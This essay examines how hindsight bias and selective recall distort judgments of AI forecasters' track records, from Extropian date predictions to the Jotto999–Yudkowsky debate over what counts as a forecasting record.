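In the original data, learning that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose someone in 2015 gave a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to AI progress as fast as what followed. Doubling those odds gives 1 to 2, or 33%. The forecaster's true Brier score is 0.64, but the remembered one is 0.44. Amodei's statement that he gave scaling about a 50% chance in 2019 could be off by this much without any dishonesty, and so could a sceptic's memory of having always expected language models to be useful.

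People in the AI risk community know about this bias. LessWrong's explainer, *Hindsight bias*, describes the Gurkha experiment. But Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that trying to ignore an outcome helps very little, so only a written forecast protects reliably against the bias. Yudkowsky remembered making an argument about car design to Hanson in 2008, but the published debate doesn't contain it.

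The bias also makes people who missed something look worse than they were. Fischhoff warned that observers who know the outcome tend to see incompetence where there was only uncertainty. An AI researcher who doubted neural networks in 2010, for example, had seen other methods win most contests.

### Forty forecasters with a 10% chance each

Even with perfect memories, people mostly hear about the forecasters who turned out right. Suppose 40 people each make a bold forecast that has a 10% chance of looking right later. About four of them will succeed. If the forecasts are independent, the chance that at least one does is

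1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.985

or about 98.5%. So there will almost certainly be somebody to interview afterwards, even if none of the 40 has any special skill. A second success tells us more. The chance that at least one of the 40 succeeds twice by luck is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. And if 12 of the 40 succeeded the first time, luck would be a poor explanation, because that happens less than once in 2,000 tries. But nobody can tell 4 out of 40 from 4 out of 5 without counting the people who failed.

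Forecasts about AI aren't independent, which changes the calculation. If all 40 people rely on the same assumption, such as that scaling will work, they succeed or fail together. The chance that anyone succeeds is then only 10%, but if one person does, all 40 do. An onlooker could easily mistake one widely shared good guess for 40 separate signs of skill.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Futurism's Track Record* similarly argues that there is so much pulp science fiction that some story will fit almost any invention. Dan Luu tried to avoid selective recall in his review of futurists by taking the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and checking predictions that were old enough to judge. All of them had poor records. But he had to pick his examples of people who had predicted well from memory, so those examples are subject to selective recall.

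Luu's list has its own bias, because futurists may become well known by being bold. In *The Problem with Futurism*, Hanson complained to a mailing list in 1998 that reporters didn't quote his friend Max More when More said something moderate, while academic journals rejected Hanson's own papers if they were about big changes. Readers expected visionaries to exaggerate and academics to be too cautious, which gave both groups a reason to do so. If Hanson was right, the extreme forecasts on both sides were more likely to survive than the sensible ones in between.

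### The Extropians' dates

That mailing list belonged to the Extropians, a group of libertarian technology enthusiasts most active in the 1990s. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Drexler all took part, so the AI risk community began partly there. In 1995 seven Extropians, including Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when various technologies would arrive. These included indefinite biological lifespans and machines that would consume asteroids and reproduce.

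The writer Maxwell Tabarrok later compared these estimates with what had happened. This is a better test than collecting the successes of famous people, because the forecasters and their answers were recorded before anyone knew the outcome. The forecasts did poorly. People still age and die, and nobody has built anything that consumes asteroids. Even Matthews cites Tabarrok's work as an example of such speculation "going badly wrong".

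Seven people are a small sample, and their predicted dates for life extension are weak evidence of how well they would have forecast AI. Tabarrok also had a reason to look at this group rather than a forgotten one, because its members went on to influence effective altruism, LessWrong and probably Bitcoin. If influence is related to foresight, that selection should have favoured them, but their predictions were still poor.

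Tabarrok also read the archived discussions and was constantly surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk the Extropians had already covered by 1996. The same group that discussed these ideas early was bad at predicting dates. *Futurism's Track Record* reports that futurists in general were also much better at predicting what would be possible than when it would arrive, though this is an impression rather than the result of a systematic survey. People who remember only the Extropians' discussions will therefore rate their foresight much higher than people who remember only their dates.

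One of the founders, writing in the Roots of Progress newsletter, prefers the first version. He says that many ideas now considered "advanced and prophetic" appeared on the list in the early 1990s. He credits Extropians with creating Bitcoin, though nobody has established who created it. He also mentions that he spent a decade running the leading cryonics organization, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them.

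### What counts as a track record

In spring 2022, forecasters on Metaculus moved their predicted date for a weak form of AGI earlier by several years. One reason was Gato, a new DeepMind model that could both chat and play games. Yudkowsky said he hadn't changed his mind at all, and complained about watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". This annoyed a Metaculus forecaster who writes as Jotto999.

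In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always says a recession may be coming, never says when, and takes credit each time the market falls. Jotto999 argued that to earn a reputation for forecasting, people have to record their forecasts in advance, word them so that everyone can agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out a fluke. Yudkowsky had done this for very few questions. Jotto999 thought he should either publish his own probabilities or stop sneering at people who did.

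Jotto999's post criticized selective evidence but was itself selective. It described Yudkowsky declining to bet against Christiano but left out the bet they did make, on the Mathematical Olympiad. Jotto999 added that bet after a reader pointed out the omission in the comments. Jotto999 also changed "claimed" to "implied" after Kokotajlo noted that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great track record.

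Yudkowsky replied that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what Metaculus would be forecasting in three years' time, which implied that the date would move earlier again, and in May it did. One reader answered that this was an easy prediction because the Metaculus date jumped around so much. It stood at 2036 at one point that July, at 2043 in September and later at 2038. Another pointed out that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten about it. This second objection seems decisive, because a remark shouldn't count as a prediction if it can only count in its author's favour.

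The verdict on Yudkowsky depends heavily on which evidence a reader happens to find. One person recalled him saying at a party in 2005 that beating the best Go players would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. Another said that he had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. A third found a register of bets in which he had lost two and won none. But in one of those he had put up 1 to win 20, which makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of winning is above about 5%, so the loss is very weak evidence of bad judgment.

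### Whether actions count

MondSemmel, a LessWrong user, made the best argument against Jotto999's standard. People can show foresight by what they do, and Yudkowsky had committed his career to AI risk decades before most others took it seriously. MondSemmel thought anyone who keeps making good long-term decisions must be forecasting well in some way, even without stating probabilities. Matthews relies on the same idea when he says the people he met in 2015 had made "a really heavy personal bet" on AI.

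Jotto999 answered that Elon Musk has been extremely successful and is still famous for missing his own deadlines. It is also hard to infer people's probabilities from their careers. Suppose a young researcher thinks that working on AI safety will do 20 times as much good as any other job if powerful AI arrives during her career, and no good otherwise. She should work on safety if she thinks the chance of that is above 5%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 already gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025, so on average they were above her threshold too. Her choice shows that she took the possibility seriously and acted on it, which most of them did not, but it doesn't show that she expected AI sooner than they did.

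A count of career bets also has to include the failures. Running a cryonics organization for ten years is a big personal bet too, and so far nobody has revived a frozen patient.

Still, MondSemmel was right that Jotto999's conditions would exclude too much. Another commenter imagined someone in 1970 predicting that future progress would come more from computers than from rockets. That person would have been right about something important, even though any exact wording might have failed on a technicality. Jotto999 suggested a set of narrower questions instead, such as how many people would own a computer and how many would have flown in a rocket.

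The discussion accidentally produced one such test. habryka, who helps run LessWrong, argued that teams of about ten people would keep producing some of the most advanced AI. That would have favoured Yudkowsky's old picture of a small group in a basement. Christiano doubted habryka's prediction. Ten months later, another reader counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he had expected large teams to matter as well.

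### Why people avoid forecasts that others can score

One commenter thought that a well-known safety advocate gains nothing by giving dates for an AI catastrophe, because nobody would be alive to credit a correct forecast and opponents would use a wrong one to call him a crank. Another replied that Yudkowsky is already famous for predicting doom, so vagueness doesn't protect him from that reputation, and it prevents anyone from showing that his model is wrong.

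Christiano, who had tried hard to find questions to bet on with Yudkowsky, gave a more general reason. He expected both of them to lose reputation from betting, because it is easier to criticize someone for a mistake than to boast about a win. If he was right, people who publish probabilities will tend to look worse than people who don't, even if they forecast equally well. Cotra's critics, for example, could find an error in her forecast for algorithms because she had published a figure.

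Some people, including sceptics, publish their forecasts anyway. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. Brooks (2019) left the original post unchanged, reprinted its tables with an added column for the first year's results, and said he would try to do the same every year for 32 years.

In a later review of Jotto999's post, David Manheim thought it focused too much on Yudkowsky. He wrote that few people in the community have a significant forecasting record, but that the community still does "tremendously better than most" in this respect. Both points seem fair. The AI Digest surveys and the graded scenarios have no real equivalent among university AI researchers, apart from the surveys Katja Grace sent them.

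### Choosing the worst predictions

Critics of AI risk thinkers can be selective too, as Garfinkel admitted he was in choosing examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes. People also remember sceptics of AI risk for single phrases. Marcus is known for saying that deep learning was hitting a wall. Ng is known for comparing fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and much less for saying in 2015 that deep learning improves with huge amounts of data.

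Selective recall can also make a critic of the community look better than his full record does. Hanson looks good if we count only his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. But he also asked researchers in several fields how far they had come towards human-level ability, and used their answers to argue that AI might take around 300 years. Christiano called these timelines "particularly crazy". One of the researchers had reported 5% progress in 20 years on analogies, the kind of reasoning needed to complete a pattern of letters. In 2022 Christiano tried ten such puzzles on an OpenAI model, and it solved nine.

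The choice of text matters just as much for Moravec. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he expected hardware to match human intelligence in "less than fifty years", which sounds much less precise than the dates people usually quote. He also wrongly thought that robotics would progress fastest on the hardest problems. Kurzweil's score depends on who grades his predictions. Luu gave him 7%, far less than Kurzweil gave himself or the volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil* gave him, though they didn't all count his predictions the same way.

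Other forecasts were made privately. Eight people in Oxford gave dates for AGI in 2017, and nobody published the results at the time. There must also have been AI researchers who expected fast progress, or expected human-level AI to take until 2100, and told only their colleagues. Nobody knows how many were in either group, so the published forecasts can't show what share of each group was right.

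### Who benefits from each version

If people believe that the AI risk community predicted everything, its members gain influence and its organizations raise money more easily. AI companies also benefit, because several of their founders come from the community or close to it, and investors like founders with foresight. The opposite story, that the community's members were cranks who got lucky, helps companies that want less regulation and commentators who have spent years mocking them.

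A third explanation, that nobody could have known, is convenient for the experts who were surprised. Matthews chose not to use this excuse, which makes his account more credible. But a writer who admits a mistake also has a more interesting story to tell than one who was roughly right all along.

The people who set the standards have interests too. Jotto999 had made forecasts on 1,114 Metaculus questions by the time of the argument, so a rule that only such forecasts count would favour Jotto999 over Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky benefits if people give credit for general insight. Kokotajlo's position did not benefit him at the time. He thought his forecasts about AGI were better than Metaculus's, but he agreed that he had hardly any track record and said it was reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him.
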